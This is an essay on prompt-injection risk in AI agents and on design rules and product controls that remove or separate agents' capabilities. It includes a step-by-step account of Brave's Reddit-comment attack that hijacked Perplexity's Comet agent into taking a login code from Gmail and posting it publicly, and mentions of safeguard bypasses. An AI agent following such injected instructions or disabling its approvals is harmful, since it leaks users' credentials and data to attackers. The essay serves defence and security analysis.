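When a customer emails a repair shop to ask whether a bicycle will be ready by Friday, an assistant answering for the owner has to read a stranger's message, look in the shop's records and send a reply. Those three capabilities make up the lethal trifecta, and the assistant needs all of them to do this job. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar calls the combination "the architectural cost of usefulness", because people want agents that read their data, understand outside material and act on both. He is right about the repair shop, but people also give these assistants a lot of work that doesn't need all three capabilities.

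### Five tasks, step by step

The table lists only the capabilities that each step of five common tasks requires, though a product may supply others. Opening a web page counts as a way to send data out.

| Task | Step | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the inbox | Read the new mail and show a summary as plain text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Answer a stranger | Read the question | No | Yes | No |
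| | Look up the answer in the user's records | Yes | Yes | No |
| | Write and send the reply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Book travel | Find free days in the calendar | Yes | No, if event titles stay hidden | No |
| | Compare flights on the web | Only dates and destination | Yes | Yes |
| | Enter passenger details and pay | Yes | Only the booking page | Yes, to one site |
| Research a purchase while logged in | Read reviews and compare prices | No | Yes | Yes |
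| | Check the member's price in the user's account | Yes | Yes, if the page shows reviews | Yes, to the shop |
| Fix a reported software bug | Read the report and the code, and write a fix | Yes, if the code is private | Yes | No |
| | Submit the fix | Only the code | Yes | Only to people who can already read the code |

Summarising the inbox never requires sending data out. Of the other four tasks, only answering a stranger inherently needs all three capabilities together. The reply depends on both the question and the records, and it goes to the stranger. An attacker doesn't have to find a hidden channel because the reply itself can carry the data out.

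Even this task may need less private data than it seems. Customers are entitled to see the records of their own bicycles, so if the harness gives the assistant only the sender's records, a malicious message can't extract anything the sender shouldn't see. The harness must verify who the sender is, though, and email addresses are easy to forge. The method also fails when a good answer depends on facts that the stranger must not learn. To answer a supplier's offer, for example, the assistant may have to weigh it against a rival's offer and the user's lowest acceptable price. In that case the assistant does need all three capabilities in one context.

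An agent that books travel mostly needs the three capabilities at different stages. It can compare options using only the dates and destination, then book using only the chosen flight, the price and the traveller's details. A hostile hotel review therefore never has to be in the same context as a passport number. The review could still lead the agent to choose a fraudulent booking site, so the user should check the site before the agent pays.

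Researching a purchase is harder to divide into separate tasks. An agent can read most reviews without logging in, but the shop's own page may show strangers' reviews next to the user's name and address, and let a logged-in visitor post a review that anyone can read. A logged-in agent that opens such a page only to check a price can then have all three capabilities at once.

To fix a bug, an agent must read both the bug report and the code. If it can access only one repository, submitting the fix exposes code only to people who could already read it. The GitHub attack by Invariant Labs was possible because the agent could also access other repositories, which it did not need for the task. Running the tests may require the agent to download packages, which creates another way for data to leave unless the packages are already installed.

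Only some of the tasks people request need all three capabilities at once. In practice, though, an agent chooses its steps as it goes and keeps them all in one context. If a user starts by asking for free days and ends by paying for a flight, the calendar, the reviews and the passport number will usually be in the same session. Dividing the work requires deciding beforehand what may pass from one step to the next, which is hard when the request is as open-ended as "sort out my trip".

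### What happened when Comet summarised a Reddit page

The best-known attack on a browser agent took place during a task that needed no private data. Perplexity's browser Comet has a built-in assistant that can read pages and operate websites for the user. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes how their team at Brave used a Reddit comment to take over a test user's Perplexity account in July 2025. The team hid the comment's instructions behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it.

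1. The user opened the Reddit page and clicked the button for a summary.
2. Comet sent part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request, and the model followed the hidden instructions.
3. The agent opened the user's Perplexity account page and read their email address.
4. It asked Perplexity for a one-time login code, using a variant of the site's address that got round the existing login.
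5. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code.
6. It posted the email address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment, where the attacker could read them.

The user did nothing after the first click. Browsers have long enforced a same-origin policy, which stops a page on one site from reading the user's data on another. The policy didn't help here because the agent visited each site itself, with the user's own permissions, and copied the code from Gmail to Reddit.

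Chaikin and Sahib ask whether a browser must be able to open an email account and send messages to summarise a Reddit discussion. An assistant limited to the page in front of the user would have done the job equally well. They recommend keeping agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing, so that users don't enter the more powerful mode by accident.

Perplexity released a first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. Brave's tests on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, and Brave published the attack a week later. Further testing showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again. Brave had a commercial interest because it was developing a similar agent for its own browser, but the attack steps are specific enough to judge without relying on its opinion of a rival. According to PPC Land, several research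 organisations reported serious flaws in Comet between August and October 2025.

### What current assistants can reach

The table compares five assistants. The Comet entry describes the version Brave tested, and Atlas will not continue as a separate product.

| Assistant | What it reads | What it holds | What it can do | Limit that applies without any change by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, July 2025 | The current page and any site it opens | The user's logged-in accounts | Open sites, request login codes, post replies | None that stopped Brave's attack |
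| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Web pages | Accounts that the user approved | Operate websites, including sending email and starting payments | Approval before it used a logged-in account |
| ChatGPT Work | Websites, connected apps and, on a desktop computer, local files | Its own signed-in browser sessions and the data in connected apps | Operate websites, edit files, send messages | Approval for each new website and for bookings and payments |
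| Claude Cowork | Files and skills that the user supplies | The contents of those files | Run code and produce documents | A short list of outside addresses |
| OpenClaw | Messages from the chat services its owner connects | Whatever its owner's computer and accounts make available | Run commands, send messages, change its own rules | The sandbox is off |

OpenAI launched the Atlas browser in October 2025 with firmer limits than Comet's. According to its help page, quoted by Futurism, the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, or use saved passwords. Fortune (2025) describes two further controls: a "logged out mode", in which the agent worked without the user's credentials, and a "Watch Mode", meant to keep the user attentive on sensitive sites. A hijacked agent could still do harm. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, the agent could do many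 of the things a logged-in user could, such as sending email and opening files stored online. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working and directed its users to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI released in July 2026, can browse in several ways, including through a cloud browser that runs on OpenAI's computers and keeps going after the user has closed their own. At first this browser could not log in to anything. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reports that OpenAI added logins on 25 August. The user types the password into a form that the model can't see, and the browser then stays signed in for later tasks. Hiding the password protects it from theft, but the agent can still read the account while the session is open.

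OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that, by default, the agent asks before it visits a new website and before it takes an action that is hard to reverse or commits the user to something, such as a payment. The first check would make it harder to send data to an unfamiliar server. It might have done little against the Reddit attack, which used only Reddit, Perplexity and Gmail, because a user could easily have approved all three already. The second check would have caught the last step only if the system treats a reply on Reddit as hard to reverse.

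The other ways of browsing give the agent access to different accounts. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser that keeps its own logins, separate from the user's. When new, this browser has only the accounts the user signs in to for a task. A Chrome extension instead lets the agent use the user's existing browser, with its open tabs and signed-in sessions, which may cover almost everything the user has an account for.

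ChatGPT Work also reaches email, files and workplace chat through connected apps. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings that range from asking before every read to allowing all actions, although the general setting for an account doesn't include that last option. OpenAI suggests using the agent to track a package through a connected mailbox and the carrier's website. The website needs only the tracking number, but an agent that can search the mailbox for it can usually search the rest of the mailbox too.

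OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* explains that a new Gmail message, a Slack message or activity on a GitHub pull request can start a task without the user. A stranger can then choose when the agent runs as well as some of what it reads. OpenAI's approval rules still apply, but a user who set up the task to save time won't be watching it.

Willison tested ChatGPT Work in August. *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026), The AI Wire's summary of his findings, reports that the product's environment for running code appeared to have open internet access. It also says he could find no explanation from OpenAI of how the product defends against prompt injection. OpenAI's launch announcement does mention one defence, a model that reviews important actions involving connected tools before they happen.

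**Claude Cowork.** Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026 as a version of its coding agent for other kinds of work. Its default list of allowed outside addresses is stricter than what Willison reportedly found in ChatGPT Work, but PromptArmor still got files out through an address on the list. Users can add web browsing with the Claude in Chrome extension. For business customers whose administrators have enabled it, the extension runs as a Cowork session. The extension has a manual mode, in which the user approves each action, and an automatic mode, in which Claude checks each action itself. An earlier copy of Anthropic's guide also lists a mode that skips all approvals.

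**OpenClaw.** Peter Steinberger's open-source assistant runs on its owner's equipment and takes requests through whatever messaging service the owner prefers. It was two months old and had over 114,000 stars on GitHub when Willison wrote about it in early 2026. McKerchar praises the admission in OpenClaw's documentation that its optional sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary". The owner has to know enough to turn the sandbox on. Otherwise, tools run directly on the machine that hosts the assistant.

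Willison called Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the most interesting place on the internet. An agent that joins it reads posts by other people's agents and publishes its own. If it can also read its owner's mail, it has all three capabilities, and the worm tests on OpenClaw show how instructions could pass from one such agent to the next. Owners don't need their agents to be on Moltbook the way the repair shop needs to reply to customers. An owner who wants to take part could use a second agent with no access to anything private.

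### Three positions on deployment

Some critics think browser agents should not yet have full access. Willison wrote in October 2025 that he was "deeply skeptical of the browser agents category as a whole". Brave had just described another attack, in which an agent opened Gmail, read the title of a recent message and put it in a web address. Chaikin and Sahib similarly argue that browser makers must have robust defences before they release agents with such powers.

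Models have improved since then. In June 2026 Willison described a challenge by Fernando Irarrázaval, who invited people to extract secrets from his OpenClaw assistant by sending it email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules against revealing credentials or running commands in response to an email. If the attempts were independent, which they probably weren't, the success rate would be below about 0.05% with 95% confidence.

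The secret was also unusually easy to protect, because no legitimate reply to an email needs to contain a credential. The repair shop's assistant can't follow such a simple rule, because it has to reveal some records and withhold others, and it decides which partly based on the stranger's message.

Willison accepted that training had made these attacks much harder, but he still advised against deploying a system in which an attack could cause irreversible damage. This objection is narrower than his scepticism about browser agents, and it does not rule out assistants that draft replies or fill a shopping basket. In an October 2025 talk, he said he got "enormous value" from running coding agents with as few restrictions as possible, but worried about the risks.

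**The benefit justifies managed risk.** McKerchar agrees the danger is serious but thinks companies will deploy these agents anyway, and that pilot projects fail when the limits are too tight. He advises security teams to assume an attacker will hijack the model, and to contain the damage with controls the model can't change. Better designs could take a long time to reach the market, since he found no mainstream agent product that had adopted the ones researchers propose.

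McKerchar also argues there is still time to prepare. He cites a Google study of a large archive of web pages, which found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025, and notes that no company has yet suffered a widely known catastrophe. The increase shows that attackers are interested, but not how often they succeed. His employer, Sophos, sells some kinds of monitoring he recommends, though much of his advice, such as turning on a sandbox, costs little.

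*ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Work cut monthly closing and forecasting by OpenAI's finance team from days to hours, and helped a salesperson produce a tailored customer demonstration within 24 hours instead of weeks. At the software company Zapier, the agent traced sales leads through email and other systems and built a weekly dashboard that revealed "seven figures in potential sales". OpenAI chose these examples to promote a product and gives no controlled comparison, but large savings on such work are plausible.

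These examples are weaker evidence for giving one agent all three capabilities. As OpenAI describes it, the finance work involves gathering the company's own figures into spreadsheets and slides, so it may include little or no text from strangers. Zapier's agent read customers' emails, but its dashboard was for the company's executives, so the agent did not have to send anything to an outsider. The sales demonstration went to a customer, but employees could have sent it themselves. A company could probably have had most of these benefits from agents with two of the three capabilities. The argument for managed risk is stronger for jobs like the repair shop's, where the benefit is the reply to a stranger.

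ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode limits its outbound requests. In a comment that Willison quotes, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, says that the mode isn't for everyone, but that the loss of functions is worthwhile for people at elevated risk because of who they are, what they work on or the kinds of data they handle. A journalist with confidential sources, for example, is more likely than most people to attract an attacker who will spend weeks on a single message. Willison welcomed the mode, but inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't give robust protection against a determined attacker.

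People can't always tell whether they are at higher risk. An attacker who hides instructions on a popular page can reach everyone whose agent reads it, with no extra effort per victim. An ordinary user's risk also changes with the task, and is much higher when they are doing their taxes than when they are looking for a recipe.

Choosing the restriction by task would solve some of this problem. Stuckey's 2025 advice for Atlas, which Willison reproduces, was to use logged-out mode whenever the task doesn't require an account and to keep logged-in mode for well-defined actions on very trusted sites. Someone researching a purchase could have the agent read the reviews while logged out and log in only to check the price. The same habit would have kept the agent from accessing Gmail while it summarised a Reddit page. But users have to remember to switch modes, and even a very trusted shop may publish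 reviews by strangers.

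## Rules and product controls that remove one capability

Separate modes for separate tasks protect only the users who remember to switch. A developer can instead build the limit into the agent, and on 31 October 2025 Meta published a rule for doing so, the Agents Rule of Two. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, Meta says, an agent must have at most two of these properties within a session:

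- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Some requests need all three capabilities. If the agent can't handle such a request by starting a new session with a fresh context window, Meta says the agent should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta is researching whether a second model could supervise the agent, but for now it prefers human approval and conventional software limits.

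Meta credits Willison's lethal trifecta as one of two inspirations for its rule. Meta added sensitive systems to the second property and state changes to the third, so the rule also applies to agents that could delete files or make payments. Willison (2025) welcomed this in *New prompt injection papers* because the trifecta covered only data theft.

### Chromium's older rule

Meta also drew on a 2019 rule from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* says that a piece of code may combine no more than two of these: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In August 2025, more than two months before Meta's post, Willison wrote that Alex Russell had pointed out to him how similar this rule was to the trifecta.

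In an unsafe language, such as C or C++, the programmer must keep each piece of data in its own part of memory. If the programmer makes a mistake, a specially crafted image or web page can overwrite other parts of memory and may take control of the program. As of March 2019, all but about five of Chromium's 130 public critical bugs were obviously of this kind. A programmer who wants to add an image decoder can comply with the rule by writing it in a safe language such as Rust, running it in a sandbox with few privileges, or accepting only images from a source that Chromium can verify cryptographically.

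The first of these options has no counterpart for agents. A decoder can be rewritten in Rust without changing its output, but nobody can yet rewrite a language model so that it reliably separates instructions from data. If the model is treated as the equivalent of the unsafe language, every agent already has one of Chromium's three properties, so it could read strangers' text or hold high privilege, but not both. Meta's rule is more lenient because it splits privilege into access and action, and lets an agent that reads strangers' text have one of them.

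Chrome's security team generally refuses to approve new code with all three properties. Some older code still breaks the rule, including the Windows networking process, which handles untrusted data in C++ and has no sandbox by default. Chromium's security developers acknowledge that the rule prevents their colleagues from shipping some features.

### Three permitted email assistants

Meta illustrates its rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary email assistant that starts with all three properties. It describes three ways to make Email-Bot comply, and Rebholz (2025), in *AI Systems Have Porous Boundaries*, objects to each of them. (His company, Evoke, sells security software for AI systems.)

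**Without untrusted input (BC).** The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, but can use private data and send replies freely. The user gets no help with messages from new customers or unfamiliar suppliers, which may be much of the work. Rebholz points out that attackers often take over real email accounts and write to the owners' contacts. A friend might also forward a stranger's message in good faith. The restriction has to apply to searches of old mail too, since most mailboxes contain many messages from strangers.

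**Without sensitive access (AC).** The assistant can read mail from anyone and send replies, but it can't access anything sensitive. Meta's example is a test environment, which is no use to someone with real mail to answer. More practically, the repair shop could set up a separate address for general enquiries and give the assistant there only the opening hours and published prices. It could tell a customer whether the shop opens on Saturdays but not whether their bicycle is ready. Customers may include private details in their questions, so the assistant should answer each question in a new session.

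**Without free action (AB).** The assistant reads everything, but it can send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. This version keeps all the searching and summarising and is probably the best of the three for most people. The user loses automatic replies to strangers and has to check drafts, which Rebholz objects puts the burden on the user.

A list of trusted recipients protects the user even when nobody is monitoring the assistant, but a hijacked assistant could still send a colleague false information or a worm. If a person checks each draft instead, the assistant still has all three properties, and the person supervises its use of the third. Meta requires this arrangement for agents that need all three, so calling it "AB" makes the assistant sound more restricted than it is. Meta's example also mentions only sending. To comply fully, the assistant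 would need similar limits on deleting mail and changing the calendar.

### Switching properties during a session

An agent can also change from one permitted pair to another within a session. In Meta's example, it starts with A and C, browsing the internet without access to anything private. It then makes a one-way switch, losing the ability to communicate and gaining access to internal systems.

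Suppose the user asks the email assistant to research a new supplier and compare its prices with a contract in the mailbox. The assistant reads the supplier's website first. An injection there could hijack it, but the only private information it has at that point is what was in the request. The harness then turns off web access and sending before it lets the assistant open the contract. The hijacked assistant can read the contract price but has no way to send it to the attacker.

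In the reverse order, the assistant reads the contract first, and then the harness removes the mailbox tool and turns on web access. The assistant's tools now give it only A and C. But removing the mailbox tool doesn't remove the contract from the assistant's context, so an injection on the supplier's website could make it put the price in the next web address it opens.

The switch has to be one-way for the same reason. Untrusted content and private data stay in the context until the session ends, so once both are there, C is the only property the harness can still remove. A harness could enforce this by tracking what enters the context and refusing any outbound or state-changing action once both kinds of material are present. That check would also allow a third order, in which the assistant reads the contract, emails a colleague about it, loses the ability to send, and then opens the supplier's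 website.

Meta doesn't detail how to make the switch safely. Its example disables only communication, but an agent hijacked on the web could also damage the internal systems it enters next, so its access to them should be read-only. The harness must also stop anything the agent started earlier that could still send data, such as a background program. Saved notes can carry an injection or a secret into a new session, so mbgsec's question about whether C includes an agent's internal state matters here too.

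The switch helps little when the assistant starts by reading the inbox, because that brings in strangers' text and private data together. From then on, the assistant can't send anything unsupervised until the session ends. To look up one of the senders on the web, the user has to start a new session and type in the name.

### The pairs that Meta first called safe

Meta's post included a diagram with a circle for each property. It labelled the area where all three overlapped "Danger" and the areas where only two overlapped "Safe". Willison liked the rule a lot but soon objected that one of those pairs isn't safe, because an agent that reads untrusted input and can change state may do harm even without private data. He saw no neat fix, since an exception for one pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

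Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system, as well as private data. An agent without B can change things and communicate freely, but it has no access to any system that matters to its user's security. It might work in a tight sandbox, for example, or be cut off from production systems. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk". One of the rule's authors accepted the criticism and explained that the rule sets a minimum for preventing the worst effects of prompt injection and was never meant to describe sufficient security.

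Ayzenberg's definition answers the objection as a matter of logic, because an agent can't damage important things it can't reach. It also gives the right result in the standard example of a harmful state change. *ROPE* (2026), which proposes a defence against injected instructions, describes an attack that makes an agent send money from the user's bank account. The agent can do this without reading any private data, so a developer who took B to mean only private data would let it run unsupervised. But the bank account is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision.

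The drawback is that B and C are then no longer independent, because a tool that can change something important always comes with both. Under the Rule of Two, an agent with such a tool must either read nothing from strangers or have someone supervise it. That is sound advice and close to what Chromium's rule would require, but a developer who only counts properties could easily miss it.

For the assistant that reads a public newsletter and can send email, the email account should count as a sensitive system, even though the assistant holds no private data and so appears to have only A and C. It sends mail from the user's own address, which the user's friends trust, and Meta names phishing messages to those friends as one of the harms it wants to prevent. Other sensitive systems are harder to recognise in advance. Few people would have described a settings file in a programming project as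 sensitive before Rehberger used one to turn off Copilot's approvals.

Ayzenberg's definition also considers only what matters to the agent's user. Another of Meta's examples, a research assistant with A and C, fills in forms and sends requests to arbitrary web addresses from a browser with no logins. A hijacker could use it to post spam on other people's websites without touching anything that belongs to the user. Meta lists spam among the threats the rule doesn't address, along with the agent's own mistakes and false information in its answers.

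Willison still saw a strong case for the rule as the best practical advice available, because the alternatives had done so badly. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and human attackers got past all 12. One of the defences was Prompt Guard, a classifier that Meta recommends using alongside its rule. Fixed attacks got past it 26% of the time and adaptive ones 94%.

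### Controls that remove each ingredient

The table compares four common controls, all of which work without anyone having to recognise an injection.

| Control | What it takes away | What the user gives up | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept text only from known people | Untrusted content | Help with anything from strangers | A known person's account is hijacked, or they pass on a stranger's text |
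| Browse without logins | Private data held in accounts | Tasks that need an account | The user's request or the agent's memory contains something private |
| Use low-value credentials | Most of what a thief could gain | Work on real data and live systems | The credential gives access to more than its owner realised |
| Block outbound requests | The way out | Live web pages, downloads and many connected services | An attacker can read what reaches a permitted address, or the harm needs no way out |

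GitHub's connector offers the first kind of control. Its lockdown mode for public repositories, which GitHub (2025) described in December 2025, shows the agent only content from people with push access (permission to change the project's code). If the agent requests an issue that a stranger wrote, it gets an error. This would have kept Invariant Labs' injection out of the agent's context. But open-source projects accept public issues largely so that strangers can report bugs, and an agent can't sort those reports if it never sees them.

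The filter must also correctly identify who has push access. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* (2026) describes a flaw that affected some versions of the connector when several people shared one server. The server checked access with the credentials of whoever had connected first, even for other people's requests, so it could misjudge which content was safe. The flaw's listed severity is 6.0 out of 10.

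Browsing without logins removes access to private data instead, and Willison calls it a "tried and tested pattern". He often has coding agents operate a browser that isn't signed in to any of his accounts. Developers can also remove capabilities by limiting an agent's tools. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that the software around the model choose the tools for each task. A research task might get tools for finding information and writing notes, but no messaging tool or credentials.

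An agent whose low-value credentials work only in a test environment has no access to sensitive systems in Ayzenberg's sense, but some problems appear only with real data. In August 2026, after Anthropic reported that its models had resisted all 720 attacks in a test, Willison said he would "double down" on finding productive ways to run agents without access to harmful tools or data.

Standard sandboxes for coding agents let them write inside the project folder but restrict network access and writing elsewhere, according to *AgentSpy* (2026), which presents a system for monitoring such agents. If a task requires software packages from an online registry, someone can add that registry to the task's allowed list. This is less trouble than allowing all network access or none, but an attacker might be able to use each added address.

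### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts outbound requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for organisations on the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to businesses that manage their own subscriptions. Free accounts can use it too, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection against prompt injection*.

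The table summarises the restrictions in OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting. Canvas is ChatGPT's workspace for editing text and code.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, which may be missing or out of date |
| Images | May not appear in ordinary answers, and ChatGPT may not fetch them from the web; uploading and generating images still work |
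| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas | The user can't give it network access |
| Files for analysis | ChatGPT can't download them, but the user can upload them |
| Connected apps, personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections |
| Connected apps, managed workspaces | The administrator decides |
| Memory and sharing conversations | Unchanged |
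| Codex's network access | Unchanged |

ChatGPT reads the stored copies inside OpenAI's own network, so the website receives no request. The owner of a chain of links like the one Ayush Paul built for Claude would learn nothing, however many the model followed. Removing images also closes the route that EchoLeak and ForcedLeak used. Ordinary code enforces these limits, which Willison (2026) considers crucial because there is no model for an attacker to manipulate.

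OpenAI first described the mode as suitable for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and said most users didn't need it. Its help page now recommends the mode more broadly, for people and organisations that handle sensitive data and want stricter protection.

Anyone who uses ChatGPT as an agent loses a lot of functionality. A user with a personal account and a connected mailbox might have to upload messages by hand, and ChatGPT couldn't then send the replies. In a managed workspace, an administrator could allow the mail app to read messages but not send them, which is roughly the third version of Email-Bot. Research is also less useful, because stored pages are a poor source for current prices or news.

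In Lockdown Mode, a stored page or an uploaded file can still contain an injection that makes an answer wrong. Since the mode leaves the memory feature unchanged, an injection might also plant a false memory that affects a later conversation without the restrictions.

Users can turn the mode off for a single chat when they need a live web page, but this can undo the protection in the same way as reversing Meta's one-way switch. If the conversation already contains a confidential report and an injected instruction, the agent could then follow the instruction and send the report out. Starting a new chat for the web search would be safer.

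Connected apps are the largest gap in managed workspaces, because Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn them off. OpenAI advises administrators to consider who could see the effects of each action. It doesn't recommend enabling untrusted apps, or allowing write actions in trusted apps if an attacker might see the result. It rates reading from a trusted app as a lower risk for sending data out, but warns that the app can still supply secrets for an attacker to steal through another channel. This advice is sensible but hard to follow when an action's effects are hidden, as with Slack's link previews.

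OpenAI says the mode should substantially reduce the risk of data theft but doesn't guarantee that it will prevent all theft. Neither its announcement nor its help page gives test results, so the case for the mode depends mainly on its design. The design is strong where it blocks requests completely and weaker where administrators choose what to allow.

### Why the way out is usually cut

Willison calls the ability to send data out "by far the easiest leg to restrict" without making a system much less useful. An assistant that summarises an inbox, for example, has to read the mail but doesn't need to send anything.

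Software can also control outbound requests more easily than it can filter out injections. An injection filter has to determine what a piece of text means or whether its author is trustworthy, while the harness can block a request based on its destination alone. A firewall can enforce the same limit on programs the agent starts. The developer still has to find every outbound route, including images, link previews and messages that another application will display.

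Restricting where an agent can send data fails when an attacker can read what reaches a permitted address. It also doesn't prevent harm inside the system, such as the deletion of a supplier's offer, or stop users from pasting a confidential price into an email themselves.

The repair shop can't remove its assistant's ability to send information outside the shop, because the assistant's job is to send customers answers from the shop's records.

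## Designs that keep all three capabilities but separate them

The repair shop's assistant could safely keep all three capabilities if nothing a customer wrote could decide what the assistant did or who received the result. The customer's email could still supply facts, such as a ticket number. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the general principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action. This includes indirect harm, such as an answer containing a link that leaks data. Unlike Meta's Rule of Two, which is based on how many of the capabilities an agent has, these designs control how text moves between them.

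Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that an agent built on current models can be both general-purpose and reliably safe, so their designs limit the tasks an agent can do.

### Fixing the plan before reading

In a plan-then-execute design, the model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, and the harness runs only those calls.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The assistant plans to read today's calendar, then send an email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar invitation can't add a third step or change the address, but it can rewrite the body of the email. The danger grows if the plan includes searching old mail and replying to the attacker, because an injection in the attacker's email could then change what the assistant searches for and hide the results in the reply as invisible characters.

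Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant's choice and order of actions should very rarely depend on what a stranger wrote, so a fixed plan makes the assistant only slightly less useful. The table shows all six of their patterns.

| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results; a malicious request can pick the wrong action |
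| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Change the contents of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only something like yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Two models | A model without tools reads untrusted text, and a model with tools never sees it | Change the text that the first model produces |
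| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the untrusted text | Change the values in the program |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the removal |

Map-reduce gives strong protection for tasks that suit it. For example, if a user wants this month's invoices sent to the accounts department, a separate model checks each file to decide whether it is an invoice. A malicious file may be wrongly sent to accounts, but it can't affect any other file.

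### Two models

The two-model pattern comes from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model receives the user's request and has the tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Between them is a controller, which is ordinary software. If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the system works like this:

1. The privileged model requests the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it under a name, such as VAR1.
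2. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the text of the email to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that it is ready.
4. The privileged model requests that the controller display VAR2, and the controller shows the user the summary.

The privileged model sees only the names VAR1 and VAR2, so the email can't give it instructions. Google's Gemini lacked this protection when its calendar agent passed a malicious event title to the orchestrator as text. Willison allows one exception, letting the privileged model see answers that the controller can check against a fixed list of categories.

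Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model defeats the design. An injection could also persuade the user to copy private data out by hand.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later pointed out another weakness. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and the document's name and Bob's address are both in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then follows its original plan and sends the document to the attacker, without reading the injection.

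### CaMeL and the file for Bob

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) presents Google DeepMind's answer to this problem, CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning"). The privileged model writes a program in a restricted form of Python (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). A special interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Anything derived from an untrusted value is also untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a set of rules.

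Suppose the user asks, "send Bob the file he asked for in his last email". The privileged model sees this request and the descriptions of the tools, but no email. It might write a program with five steps:

| Step | Value it produces | Where the value comes from | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look Bob up in the contacts | Bob's address | The user's own contacts | Trusted |
| Fetch the latest email from that address | The email | Whoever wrote it | Untrusted |
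| Have the quarantined model find the file name | The file name | The email | Untrusted |
| Fetch the file with that name | The file | The user's storage, but the email determined which file | Private, and influenced by untrusted text |
| Send the file to Bob's address | None | | The interpreter checks the rules first |

In Willison's example, email recipients must be trusted. The address comes from the user's contacts, so the interpreter sends the file. If the program had taken the address from the email instead, the interpreter would have labelled it untrusted and could have asked the user to approve it. An injection in the email therefore can't redirect the file, add a second recipient or make the assistant delete anything.

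If the only rule concerns the recipient, whoever wrote the email can still change the file name and have the assistant send Bob any file it can fetch. This is an embarrassing mistake if Bob forwarded a stranger's text in good faith, but theft if he is dishonest or someone has taken over his account.

A second rule could use the other label and let the program send a file only to people who already have permission to read it. That would stop the theft, but it would also block the user from sharing a file with Bob for the first time unless the user approved it. If the program had the quarantined model write a covering note, the injection could control the note too, and a worm could spread through it to Bob's assistant.

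Labels that specify who may read each record would suit the repair shop. The shop could label each repair record with its customer as the only outsider allowed to read it, and the program could send its reply to the address in the record. Someone who forged a customer's address would learn nothing, because the reply would go to the real customer.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits email at all, an injected prompt can still leak data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL checks where the data in each message came from.

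### FIDES

CaMeL's privileged model writes its program in advance, while Microsoft's FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time. FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), labels everything in that loop, using one label for whether outsiders could have influenced a piece of data and another for who may read it.

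When the agent combines two documents, only people who may read both may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Cal may read the first document, and Ben, Cal and Dee may read the second, then

{Ana, Ben, Cal} ∩ {Ben, Cal, Dee} = {Ben, Cal}.

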